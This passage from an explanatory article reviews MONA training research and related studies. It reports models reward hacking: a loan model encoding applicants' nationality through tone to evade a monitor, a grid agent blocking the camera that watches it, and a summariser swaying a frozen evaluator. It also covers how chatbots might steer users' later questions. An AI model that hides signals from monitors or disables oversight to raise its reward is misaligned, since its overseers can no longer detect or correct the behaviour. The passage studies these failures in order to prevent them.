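In the loan task, the same language model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

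The model trained on the sum scored above that limit. It never named the nationality but conveyed it through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change made little difference to it.

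This resembles the earlier example in which a forecaster hides a message in the last digit of a price. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not stop the model from using tone, and did not cause it to do so either. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone instead. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

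#### Blocking the camera

In the third task, an agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The agent did the task as intended when it was optimised over one step, but it blocked the camera more often as the researchers included more future steps in the optimisation.

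Farquhar and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training merely keeps an agent from discovering that it can block the camera. They started a neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the agent avoids blocking the camera because of the reward itself, and not just because of a lack of exploration.

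### Approval that depends on results

The short-sighted agents stayed safe only if the approval was based on judgement rather than results. Another version of the loan task gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward from the copy's decision as the approval. The agent being trained got no credit for its own later decision, but it quickly learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the loans.

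A firm that scored its forecasts with the learned evaluator described earlier, which predicts the month's total, would be making the same mistake.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the same grid with the camera and tried replacing perfect approval with approval that a model had to learn. In the reference data released with the original work, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the job properly in 7.7%. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never blocked it and did the job properly in 99.9% of cases.

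Heath trained two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated in the test, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the result to too little training. Because the agent usually failed at a simple task, its lack of cheating is little evidence that a competent agent would be safe under learned approval.

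### Passing a test through weakness

With learned approval, good behaviour may only reflect a weak learner. Farquhar and colleagues report another such case, from an auction task that they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the prize more in half of them. Under ordinary training, they could have earned more by taking turns to win at a very low price. They sometimes tried this and received higher rewards, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how they bid under MONA.

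The agents didn't learn to act on the incentive, even though it was present and the reward covered the whole series. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the learning problem. If they had tested only ordinary training, and only in this task, they might have concluded that adding up rewards was harmless, even though a stronger agent could find the arrangement that these agents dropped.

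The comparisons are more informative when ordinary training produces the unwanted strategy and short-sighted training, with the same model and rewards, does not. The programming and loan tasks meet that condition, but each has only two steps, and the researchers designed both to make cheating possible. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The results show that summed reward can teach this behaviour, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

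Short-sighted training has limits that a larger model wouldn't remove. It can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a program that stores the expected answer to every test. An agent can also happen upon a strategy with later benefits because the first step looks good now. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so looking less far ahead doesn't guarantee a lower total.

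They also warn that a model with a learned "character" might pursue long-term strategies that its reward doesn't encourage. Tests on a weaker model can't rule this out for a stronger one, because the stronger model may have learned different aims before the short-sighted training started.

### Answering systems in use

No published study seems to have observed a deployed answering system that learned to steer later questions to raise its score. Such steering would most likely be found in a chatbot trained on user feedback over whole conversations, since its reward would resemble cumulative scoring. Existing studies of real chats show only that answers and later questions are connected.

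*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined about 140,000 conversations from about 8,000 users. People settled into habits in how they phrased requests, but they started experimenting again when the model changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This is evidence that a different model can lead people to ask differently, but not that either model benefited from the new ways of asking or had learned to cause them.

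In another set of chat logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long, on average, after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A user already attached to a chatbot may both receive such messages and keep talking, so the correlation doesn't show that the messages prolonged the conversation.

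User requests also change for reasons unrelated to earlier answers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies how requests after a model's release differ from those in its training data, and notes that requests vary with time, place and user group. If a firm's analysts began asking easier questions after it installed a new forecaster, the firm would have to rule out a quieter market or a change of staff before attributing the change to the forecaster.

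A company that doesn't train its models to steer later questions can still favour one that gets easier questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two models and compares the results. All 200 users start with a routine writing request. Those who get an unusable answer leave, those who get an adequate one make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult. The new model gives excellent answers more often, so more of its users go on to make difficult requests.

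| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable answers to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable answers to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Usable answers in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model does at least as well on both kinds of request, but the old one has the higher average. A company that kept the model with the higher average would be selecting for performance over several questions, as population-based training does, even if it had trained both models on one answer at a time.

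Li shows that testing both models on the same fixed set of requests measures something different from a live trial, and that neither method is always enough to identify the better model. A fixed set would correctly favour the new model here, but it can't measure how each model changes what people ask. Li therefore recommends that companies report which kinds of request each model received and its success rate on each kind. In the forecasting case, the firm would compare its forecasters on the same list of questions and separately record how often the analysts using each forecaster went on to ask a hard question.
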